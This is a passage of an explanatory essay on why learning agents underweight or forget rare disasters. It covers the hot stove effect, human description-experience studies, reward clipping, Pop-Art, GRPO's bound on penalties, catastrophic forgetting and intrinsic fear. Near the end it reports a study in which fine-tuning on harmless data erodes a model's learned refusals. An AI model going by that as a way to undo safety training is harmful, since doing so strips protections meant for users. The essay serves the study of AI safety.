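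With the very rare loss, 61% of robots stay on the fast route, whether the loss is 8,000 or 50,000. A robot's choice depends only on whether it has had a collision yet, so it doesn't show whether the risk is worth taking. If the fast route isn't worth the risk, the main error is staying on it.

The 39% of robots that leave the worse route are right to leave it, but they greatly overestimate its danger. A robot that has its first collision on trip 1,000 has an average of (1,000 − 50,000)/1,000 = −49. It would give up 49 units per trip to avoid the fast route, about 12 times the correct amount of 4, and it never corrects this estimate because it never takes that route again. Longer training would put nearly every robot on the right route, but only after each had hit a pedestrian.

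Exploration prevents a robot from abandoning a route completely. The robot with a step size of 0.01 favoured the fast route about 94% of the time when it took that route on every trip. If it instead follows its estimates but picks a route at random on one trip in ten, it takes the fast route on only one trip in 20 after a collision. It needs about 620 collision-free trips on that route to recover, which now takes more than 12,000 trips in all. As a result, it favours the fast route only about 45% of the time. The hot stove effect offsets much of the carelessness, but the robot still alternates between underestimating and overestimating the danger.

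### Risks people read about and risks they experience

Psychologists have studied similar choices in people. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents and doctors can both read that figure, but doctors have also vaccinated many children, and few of them have ever seen a seizure follow. The two groups may therefore disagree about the vaccine.

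In an experiment that Barron and Erev published in 2003, people chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always took away 3 points. The other took away 32 points with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, which is slightly worse on average. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports that people chose the risky button 60% of the time. They saw only the result of the button they pressed, so the hot stove effect should have driven them away from the risky one. When people could instead choose between a sure gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, they chose the gamble only 28% of the time, although it was now better on average. Both results suggest that people gave the rare outcome too little weight.

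Hertwig and colleagues directly compared choices based on experience with choices based on description. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices from a set of six problems. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, to see sample outcomes, and then made one choice for real money. One problem was the same choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if the sampling group underweighted rare outcomes.

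People who read about a rare loss, rather than learning about it from experience, tend to give it too much weight. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that only 20% of people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a sure loss of 5. Experience can override a description when people have both. In a later experiment, participants read that they could lose 1 for sure or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. About half chose the gamble at first, but after five rounds of seeing the results, 65% did.

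The hot stove effect also appears in people. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) repeated one of Barron and Erev's problems with 42 students in Kyoto, who chose 400 times between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble pays more on average, and its rare outcome is a payoff of zero. People who underweight that zero should choose the gamble more often, while the hot stove effect should make them choose it less. Barron and Erev's participants chose the gamble 63% of the time, but Fujikawa's chose it only 48% of the time, which Fujikawa interprets as the two effects cancelling out. Six of the students took the gamble no more than twice, too few times to discover that it was better. But in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that when the odds changed over time, the typical participant did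 not learn to avoid risk.

### What causes the gap

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the underweighting of rare events reported by Hertwig and colleagues came from sampling error rather than from how people weigh evidence. The median student drew only 15 samples per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicted. Someone who has never seen a loss of 32 is not underweighting it, and could even be overweighting the rare events that appear in the sample.

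The original results give this argument considerable support. In the problem with the 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews attempts to remove the sampling error. Having people draw 50 or 100 samples shrank the gap but didn't close it, and neither did giving them samples that matched the true probabilities. Two studies instead gave the description group the exact frequencies that the sampling group had seen. The gap vanished in one study, and in the other only for small samples.

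Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, had participants draw all 100 balls from each of two boxes, with pencil and paper to keep a tally, and then choose a box for a final draw. The risky box offered a 10% chance of $40 or, in a second version, a 20% chance of $20. The risky box was chosen by 38% of these participants, compared with 56% of people who read the odds instead. The rare event was a prize, so this experiment does not show directly how people treat rare losses.

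In a second experiment, 24 students chose for 100 rounds between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. All of them saw the same outcomes, including exactly 15 large losses, and they also saw the result of the option they didn't choose. This removed both the sampling error and the hot stove effect, yet they chose the gamble 74% of the time. The students knew that the large losses happened and, when asked, put the chance of one at 27% on average, nearly twice the true figure.

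In a 2018 meta-analysis of studies in which people sampled before choosing, Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when sampling error was almost absent. Fox and Hadar therefore seem to have been right about most of the original effect, though their argument can't explain why students who had seen every loss still preferred the gamble.

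### What carries over to artificial learners

The sampling argument applies to any learner, because it depends only on probability. Erev points out that most samples of 13 or fewer outcomes don't include an event that has a 5% chance of occurring. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 per trip, most samples of up to 6,931 trips don't include one. A robot makes far more trips than a student makes button presses, but the disasters that matter to its designers are also far rarer, so the robot can be just as poorly informed about them.

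The psychological causes are less likely to carry over. One candidate is recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes extra weight. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%, but Hertwig and Erev report that later studies found little or no such effect. Erev notes that when people choose repeatedly, their response to a rare loss is weakest about three rounds afterwards and strongest after 11 to 16. In contrast, the response of a Q-learner with a constant step size is strongest immediately after the loss and then steadily fades.

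The students Barron and Ursino studied also overestimated the chance of a loss while choosing as if it were small. A basic Q-learner can't do this, because it has no separate estimate of the probability and chooses by its value estimates alone. The 60% and 74% figures are therefore evidence about people and don't predict how often a robot would take the same gamble.

One way to prevent the hot stove effect is to show the learner what reward the untaken option would have given, and a simulator could do this for the robot. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that such information makes learners take more risks. That helps when they have wrongly abandoned a good option. But if disasters are so rare that the extra results contain none either, a robot that was avoiding the fast route for some minor reason may start taking it.

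### Language models that choose from past outcomes

Language models can learn from outcomes listed in their prompts without any change to their weights. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 100 choices between a sure 0 and a gamble. The gamble had a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 0.1. The models took the gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received the history of outcomes, while people took it in 71%.

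The models reached this result by a cruder method than people did. The rule "choose whichever option paid more last round" matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in this task, but only 67% of people's. After a loss of 10, the models usually avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. The task showed the payoffs of both options, as in Barron and Ursino's second experiment, so the hot stove effect had little chance to occur.

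In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models either the odds of each gamble or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Among the leading models, those trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did so almost as reliably from past outcomes as from stated odds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices differed more between the two formats. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and of most of the open reasoning models, differed a great deal.

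Ge and colleagues fitted curves to the choices, and the fits suggest that most of the leading conversational models gave small probabilities too much weight when they read histories. Horowitz and Plonsky found the opposite, but their models received results round by round, while those in Ge and colleagues' study read a finished history. Ge and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact fitted values.

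Ge and colleagues supplied the histories, so a model's choices could not affect what it saw. Their results show how well models use evidence about risk, but not whether models choosing their own actions would gather enough of it. Even a model that makes perfect use of 100 outcomes will usually learn nothing about a 1-in-10,000 disaster, because 99% of histories that long don't contain one.

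## How clipping and normalising rewards shrink large penalties

In the earlier examples, a robot that hit a pedestrian received the full penalty of 50,000, and its value estimate moved in proportion. Many training methods weaken this link by limiting the size of the signal a neural network learns from, because one enormous correction can ruin the network's other predictions. The limit can also make an agent underestimate how bad a ruinous outcome is, even after experiencing it many times.

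### Reward clipping

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a Q-learner whose value estimates come from a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained DQNs on seven Atari games, using the same settings for each. They changed every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1 during training because the games' scores differ greatly in scale. This limited the size of the corrections to the network and let one learning rate work for all seven games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

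In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can score 1,600 points and eating a pellet scores 25, but clipping turns both rewards into +1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the frequency of its rewards instead of their sum.

Suppose the delivery robot earns rewards of 1 along the way, ten on the fast route and nine on the slow one. Clipping doesn't change these rewards, but it cuts the collision penalty from 50,000 to 1. The robot should then give up at most 0.0001 units per trip, instead of the correct 5, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision. But if each trip ends with a single reward of 10 or 9, clipping turns both into +1, and the robot should slightly prefer the slow route because it is safer. Clipping shrinks large gains as well as large losses, so its effect on the robot's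 attitude to risk depends on how designers divide up the reward.

A clipped penalty also can't outweigh what an agent earns from ordinary play. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of +1 at every step is worth up to 100 in total, while the worst single penalty is −1. In *Trial without Error*, a study of how human overseers can block catastrophic actions, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) set the penalty in two games above anything the agent could earn in an episode. They couldn't do so in Space Invaders because their agent there used clipping.

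A later version of DQN also clipped the prediction error in each update to between −1 and +1. This hides how severe a penalty is even when the rewards are not clipped. When the robot's estimate of the fast route's advantage is near +1, a collision can lower it by no more than the step size, and clean trips then raise it again. The two effects balance at an estimate of about 0.9999, although the correct value is −4. The estimate would be the same whether the penalty was 50,000 or 50 million.

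### Rescaling that keeps the real size

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative, Pop-Art, which keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values the network is learning to predict. The network is trained to output (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the original value, and the program multiplies the output by σ and adds μ to recover a prediction in the original units. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that these recovered predictions stay the same.

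If each new value has a weight of β in the running averages, the rescaled value lies within ±√((1 − β)/β). At β = 1/10,000, this limit is about 100. Suppose the robot has its first collision after a long run of clean trips, each worth +1 relative to the slow route. The running average drops to −4, σ rises to about 500, and the rescaled value is about −100. A loss ten times as large would also give about −100, but σ would be about 5,000. The program multiplies by σ to get the real value, which preserves the difference in severity.

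Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of them, and its agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to go after a valuable mothership. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. The results show that agents behave differently when rewards aren't clipped, but none of the games tested how Pop-Art handles a very rare, very large penalty.

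According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), large Atari agents later tended to compress the values with a squashing function instead. A typical function turns a gain of x into about √(x + 1) − 1 and treats losses symmetrically. This preserves the order of outcomes but distorts the values of gambles. If the robot averages the squashed results of its fast trips and then reverses the squashing, it values the fast route at +0.94 instead of −4, as though the penalty for a collision were about 630.

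### The bound on group-normalised advantages

Policy-gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage, meaning those that did better than some baseline, and lower the probability of actions with a negative advantage. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version for language models called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, 64 in the paper. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

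Suppose one attempt in a group of G ends in disaster and scores L less than the others, which all score the same. The disaster is L(G − 1)/G below the group average, and each of the others is L/G above it. The average squared distance is L²(G − 1)/G², so the standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G. Dividing gives

advantage of the disaster = −[L(G − 1)/G] ÷ [L√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1)

The size of the penalty, L, cancels out, so with eight attempts the disaster's advantage is −2.65 and each other attempt's is +0.38, whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000,000. With 64 attempts, the disaster's advantage is −7.94. If the other attempts' scores vary, the disaster's advantage can be closer to zero than these values, but never further from it.

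Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G. The limit for eight attempts is then 2.47. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this figure for the opposite case, in which one attempt scores higher than the rest. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives a formula for correct answers that reduces to √(G − 1) when only one attempt is correct. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

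The division also magnifies small differences. Suppose the robot trains in groups of eight trips, four on each route, with rewards of 10 and 9. The table shows the total advantage of the four fast trips. A positive total makes the robot more likely to take the fast route.

| Group of eight trips | Total with the division | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | +4 | +2 |
| One collision costing 50,000 | −1.5 | −25,000 |
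| One collision costing 5,000,000 | −1.5 | −2,500,000 |

With four fast trips per group, about one group in 2,500 contains a collision. Without the division, that group outweighs the other 2,499, so the robot learns to take the slow route. With the division, the groups without a collision contribute nearly +10,000 in total and the collision subtracts 1.5, so the robot learns to take the fast route. Collisions would have to occur in most groups to change this. The robot therefore responds to how often collisions happen, but hardly at all to how bad they are.

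GRPO can still teach an agent to avoid disasters when doing so doesn't mean giving up other rewards. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that when every answer is simply right or wrong, GRPO maximises a quantity that always increases with the probability of a right answer. If every attempt ends in either success or disaster, GRPO therefore favours fewer disasters, regardless of how severe they are. Problems arise when the agent has to give up a common, minor gain, such as arriving sooner, to avoid a disaster.

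### What researchers have measured

The bound and the robot's choice are derivations. The clearest measurement of the same cancellation is in Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed the task, this extra reward was the main remaining difference between attempts, and the division scaled it up to full strength. Wang multiplied the extra reward by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and the agents' success rate fell to 1% or less in all three runs. Removing only the division brought performance back to that of agents without the extra reward. The extra reward was tiny rather than huge, but its coefficient cancelled out just as L does.

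When designers add a safety penalty to other rewards and then normalise the sum, the penalty's effective weight can differ from the one they chose. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that the effective weight is the chosen weight multiplied by the penalty's standard deviation and divided by the sum's. In a driving benchmark, they wanted a model to keep to the drivable area in 99% of scenes, and their procedure automatically raised the penalty's weight whenever the model fell short. The weight rose nearly to its maximum, but the model complied in only 88.7% of ordinary scenes. Normalising each reward separately before combining them raised compliance to 92.8%.

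The distortion can also make an agent too cautious. In a gridworld with lava, Girgis and colleagues allowed the agent to step on lava in up to 1% of cases. When the rewards were summed, the agent avoided lava almost entirely, even though the chosen weight was small. Violations in both tests were fairly common and all counted equally, so the tests don't show what happens with a rare, ruinous outcome.

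Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also recommend separate normalisation, mainly because GRPO gives the same advantages to a pair of attempts scoring 0 and 1 as to a pair scoring 0 and 2. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) notes that separate normalisation gives infrequent signals, such as safety violations, a large normalised advantage, so they reliably influence training. The bound still applies within the safety reward, so a lone scratch and a lone death produce the same safety advantage. But the designers now apply their weight after the division, so it no longer cancels. In the robot example, weighting safety about 6,600 times as heavily as speed would be enough to make the robot choose the slow route, provided no later step rescales the total.

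### Leaving out the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They wanted to stop GRPO from giving extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right, and weren't addressing severity. DeepSeek has since dropped the division too, in the version of GRPO described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

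Evidence on whether removing the division improves training is mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used graded scores for written answers, where a spread from 0 to 1 means much more than a spread from 0.45 to 0.55. In a diagnostic run, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. But in the tool-use experiments in *GDPO*, removing the division didn't make the model's tool calls more correct, and the model failed to learn the required format.

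Even without the division, other parts of the training program can limit the effect of a large penalty. One of the most common is gradient clipping. The gradient is the list of changes to the network's parameters computed from a batch of experience. If its overall size exceeds a set maximum, the program scales all the changes down proportionally to meet it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* uses a maximum of 1, and Saunders and colleagues used 10 for their Space Invaders agent. Once a collision has pushed the gradient past the maximum, a worse collision has almost no additional effect. Clipping also reduces what the network learns from the rest of the batch.

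GRPO usually also limits how far one batch can change the policy. With a typical limit of 0.2, training on a batch stops lowering the probability of a bad action once it has fallen by about 20%. The limit has an effect only if the program makes several updates from the same batch.

Many programs also use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's change by a running measure of its recent gradients. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam seemed to cancel out much of the difference in reward scale between Atari games. With Adam's usual settings, a single enormous gradient after a long run of small ones moves a parameter by about 32 times the learning rate in total, however large the gradient. It also slows learning from ordinary gradients for a while afterwards, and a larger penalty makes this slowdown last longer.

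### The case for normalising

An agent trained without any of these limits might learn nothing useful. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured gradient sizes across the 57 Atari games. Without clipping or Pop-Art, typical sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all. With Pop-Art, the typical sizes for 95% of the games fell roughly between 1 and 20.

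The researchers also tested Pop-Art on rare, large values. They trained a small network to convert binary numbers to decimal. The numbers were below 1,024, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a step size small enough to keep the rare example from disrupting learning, but the network then barely improved on the common numbers. Pop-Art could use a step size ten times as large and made much smaller errors. The network could learn the rare number separately because its input was always distinctive, whereas a robot has no such clue when a collision happens on a trip that looks like any other.

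For language models, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation reduces the influence of questions with widely varying rewards, which makes gradients less noisy and training more stable. A gentler option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. A group with a disaster then counts for more than a group with only trivial differences, but the same algebra still limits the disaster's advantage. In a batch of 1,024 attempts, a lone disaster's advantage can't fall below −√1,023, or about −32.

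Some limit on the size of each update is probably unavoidable with neural networks, and Saunders and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning may not always handle extreme penalties correctly. But a method can limit updates and still preserve information about how severe a penalty was. Pop-Art does this by keeping the scale and restoring it in the value estimate. GRPO loses that information because it discards the scale after dividing by it.

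## Why trained agents forget disasters and repeat them

An agent may repeat a disaster even after receiving the full penalty and learning to avoid it. Neural networks can lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The term covers the loss of any learned skill, such as parking a car, not just lessons from disasters. Agents that learn from their own experience are especially prone to this problem because avoiding a disaster keeps it out of their new training data.

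*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) describes a cycle in which agents forget disasters and repeat them. An agent has some disasters and learns to avoid them by training on that experience. Because it now avoids them, its new data contains almost no disasters. Further training on this data shifts the network's estimates for the dangerous states, until the agent repeats the disaster. The cycle can continue for as long as training does.

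### Why a network forgets and a table doesn't

A table stores a separate value estimate for every pair of state and action. If the delivery robot's table values crossing a dangerous junction at −4 relative to a detour, and the robot never crosses there again, the entry stays at −4. (Collision-free crossings of that junction would still raise it, as in the earlier examples with a constant step size.)

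A network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so learning about one state changes the estimates for others. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, write out the size of this side effect. After a small training step on an example xₜ, the output for a different input x changes by roughly

step size × error at xₜ × ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(xₜ)⟩

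The last term, the inner product of two gradients, measures how much the outputs for x and xₜ depend on the same weights. When x and xₜ differ, this term is zero in a table but usually nonzero in a network, which is also why a network can generalise from one junction to another.

Suppose the robot's rounds include many junctions, and crossing a junction instead of taking a detour gains 1. One junction also carries the collision risk from the earlier examples, so the true advantage of crossing it is −4. The network has a weight u for all junctions and a weight v for a faint visual cue found only at the dangerous one, a blind corner. It estimates the advantage as u for a safe junction and u + v/3 for the dangerous one. At the start, u is 1 and v is 0.

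A burst of collisions lowers the estimate for the dangerous junction to −4. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so u falls by 4.5 and v by 1.5. The estimate for safe junctions drops to −3.5, and the robot avoids all junctions, except when it occasionally crosses one to explore. Nearly all of these are safe, and crossing them gradually brings u back to 1. That also adds 4.5 to the estimate for the dangerous junction, raising it to +0.5, so the robot starts crossing there again without any new experience of it.

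The network could have represented both facts, since u = 1 and v = −15 gives the right value for every junction. Training on a steady mixture of safe and dangerous crossings would have led to those values. The robot forgot the danger because its collisions came all at once and its safe crossings came afterwards.

Errors in an agent's estimates can cause drift. Lan and colleagues point out that these errors arise even within a single task, because the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and temporal-difference methods learn from estimates that are themselves changing. A large replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the learner draws random samples, hides much of the resulting forgetting. The researchers trained DQNs on four small tasks with buffers of 32 to 10,000 steps. Performance with the usual kinds of network fell sharply as the buffer shrank. It stayed high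 when they changed the network's units so that each responded only to a narrow range of inputs, which meant that dissimilar states shared fewer active weights.

That result qualifies the claim by Lipton and colleagues that the problem does not depend on the architecture of a conventional feedforward network, since architecture can evidently make forgetting much milder. A buffer helps prevent an agent from forgetting what it learned about disasters only while some disasters remain in the buffer.

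### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues built a simple environment, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle. A player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes upward to the right. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and receives a reward equal to its position. A player that moves past either end falls off, which ends the episode and all further reward. Episodes start somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, so a player that always moves right falls off after roughly 25 to 75 turns.

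The best policy is to move right from positions below some threshold and left from positions above it. A DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but as training continued, it alternated between that policy and one that moved right from every position. Every network trained in the study soon settled at a constant rate of falls per turn, and more training didn't reduce it.

The shape of the reward probably makes this lesson easy to forget. Further right is better everywhere the agent normally goes, and only the falls contradict that trend. Once falls become scarce in the data, a network that extends the trend will overvalue the last steps before the cliff. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, but causes an injury if it goes just past the best one.

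The DQN also kept failing in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN again settled at a constant failure rate, typically with 4,000 to 5,000 failures over a training run.

The agents in these experiments kept repeating their mistakes, but forgetting may not have been the only cause. Lipton and colleagues cite earlier research that found Q-learning with approximate values can oscillate or diverge for other reasons.

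### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, stores what the agent learns about danger in a second network. It assumes that the program can recognise a catastrophe once it has happened. When an episode ends in one, the program puts the last k states into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer, where k is called the fear radius. The second network, called the fear model, is a classifier trained to predict whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. Half of its training examples always come from the danger buffer, however rare catastrophes have become.

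The fear model's output F(s′), between 0 and 1, lowers the target that the Q-network learns from:

y = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the penalty. (The formula leaves out the discount factor.) An agent that strays near the cliff now receives a penalty and can turn back, so it can relearn the danger without falling. The equal split between the buffers also causes F to overstate the probability of a catastrophe, which makes the agent more cautious.

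The fear radius had to suit the environment. In Adventure Seeker, where a few steps are enough to escape, Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40. When they tried a short radius in Cart-Pole, some agents had only a few hundred failures, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger exactly five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to save it. A radius of 20 gave earlier and more graduated warnings. But early in training the pole always fell within 20 steps, so every state counted as dangerous. Lipton and colleagues therefore had to phase in the fear penalty over a million steps. With these settings, agents with intrinsic fear had far fewer catastrophes than plain DQNs in both environments.

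Lipton and colleagues also tried the more obvious fix of sampling catastrophes from the agent's memory more often, but it did no better than a plain DQN. Extra replay still relies on the Q-network to remember which states are dangerous, while intrinsic fear stores this in a separate network whose training data always include dangerous states. Their comparison covered only toy problems, though, so it doesn't show that replay can never work.

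Fear can also reduce an agent's reward by keeping it out of places where it ought to go. In a later version of the paper, Lipton and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that learns the altered task perfectly loses at most λε of reward per step on average compared with the best policy. Here ε is the fraction of steps the best policy spends in the danger zone, and λ is the most that fear subtracts on any of those steps. Subtracting fear therefore lowers the best policy's average reward by at most λε. The policy that is best under the altered reward does at least as well under that reward, and its ordinary reward is no lower than its altered reward because fear never adds anything.

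With a fear factor of 40, this guarantee is informative only if the best policy spends less than 1 step in 40 in the danger zone, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. It is therefore better suited to tasks where good behaviour stays well clear of danger than to tasks that require working close to it, such as shaving someone with a razor. False alarms outside the danger zone would add to the loss.

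The later version also reports mixed results on Atari games. Agents with intrinsic fear outperformed plain DQNs in Asteroids, and in Freeway they learned to score while the plain DQN never did in the time allowed. The Seaquest result is the least encouraging for safety, because agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than plain DQNs but had about as many catastrophes.

### The Pong learning-rate test

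A test by Saunders and colleagues comes closer to isolating forgetting. Their agent played the Atari game Pong, and they defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. An overseer blocked every such move and penalized the agent for trying it, so the researchers counted attempts. After the agent had mastered the game, it still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes.

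The agent might have repeated disasters by chance. It chose its moves at random according to probabilities from its network, so it would occasionally pick even a very unlikely one. Continued training might also have kept changing the probabilities. To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues made the agent always choose its most probable move, set the learning rate to zero, or did both.

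| How the agent chose moves | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices made the attempts more than six times as frequent, which is evidence against chance as the main cause. Turning off learning cut the attempts by three quarters when the agent's choices were random, and eliminated them when the randomness was also removed. Saunders and colleagues concluded that these results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting.

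They also tracked the probability the network gave to a catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. At 10⁻⁹ the agent practically never tries the action, so it receives no penalties that would keep the probability low, and updates from ordinary play can push it back up. At 0.3 the agent soon tries the action and learns again to avoid it.

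This may also explain why removing the randomness made the problem worse. An agent that chooses at random receives some penalties while the probability of the catastrophic move is still rising. An agent that always picks the most probable move receives none until the catastrophic move has become the most probable, and then it makes that move every time the situation arises.

The test shows that continued learning caused most of the attempts, but a learning rate of zero stops every kind of change to the network, so the test can't identify which kind was responsible. For instance, the agent's training included a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which could have helped raise the probability of moves it had rejected. Still, the swing from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3 means a tester could have found the agent extremely careful or quite reckless, depending on when they tested it. Freezing the network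 would end the drift but preserve whatever harm weight it had at that moment.

### Forgetting in recent reinforcement learning

Those experiments used small networks that learned from scratch, and more recent networks of that kind still forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four angles, one angle at a time, for 500,000 steps each. They compared several algorithms, including PPO, which learns only from data collected by its current policy and then discards it, and SAC, which keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer.

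PPO's success at the first angle collapsed as soon as training moved on to the second. SAC kept its skill until about step 1.25 million, when data from the first angle had shrunk from half the replay buffer to a quarter. Agents trained on all four angles together learned each one about as well as agents trained on that angle alone, so the networks had room for all four skills. Disasters would usually make up far less than a quarter of a buffer, and once an agent learns to avoid them, newer data replaces the old examples even if the task never changes.

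Nolle and colleagues also trained PPO with elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for reducing forgetting that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. By the end of training, the success rate on earlier angles had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without the method and 76 with its best settings.

Large language models forget much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and tested them on others, including two tests of safety. After supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 11 points on those questions but lost an average of 39 on the other tasks. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it gained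 15 points and lost nothing on the other tasks.

Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates as it trains. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their tests. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *RL's Razor*. Learning from its own answers just makes some of a model's existing answers more likely and others less likely, and the model tends to end up at a solution close to where it started. In their experiments, the further a model's answers on the new task had shifted, the more it forgot. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the size of the shift and forgetting. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that, after training on simulated household and customer-service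 tasks, agents that used reinforcement learning forgot less on nearly all benchmarks than those that used supervised training.

On-policy learning alone can't be enough to prevent forgetting, because PPO and the Pong agent also learned on-policy and forgot badly. A large pretrained model probably benefits from starting with most of the abilities it needs, so that training changes it only a little. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to forget too once the new task was far enough from the starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues note that their finding hasn't been tested on the largest models.

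The order of training stages also matters, since a developer may fine-tune a model after it has learned to refuse harmful requests. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model to give one fixed refusal, after which it gave harmful answers to 24% of a set of dangerous requests. That rose to 87% after they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Refusals that explained what was wrong with each request lasted somewhat better, with harmful answers rising from 11% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stock phrase with little connection to the request is easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite. They used supervised and preference-based training, so their figures don't contradict the safety results of Chen and colleagues.

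### Language models that lose solved problems

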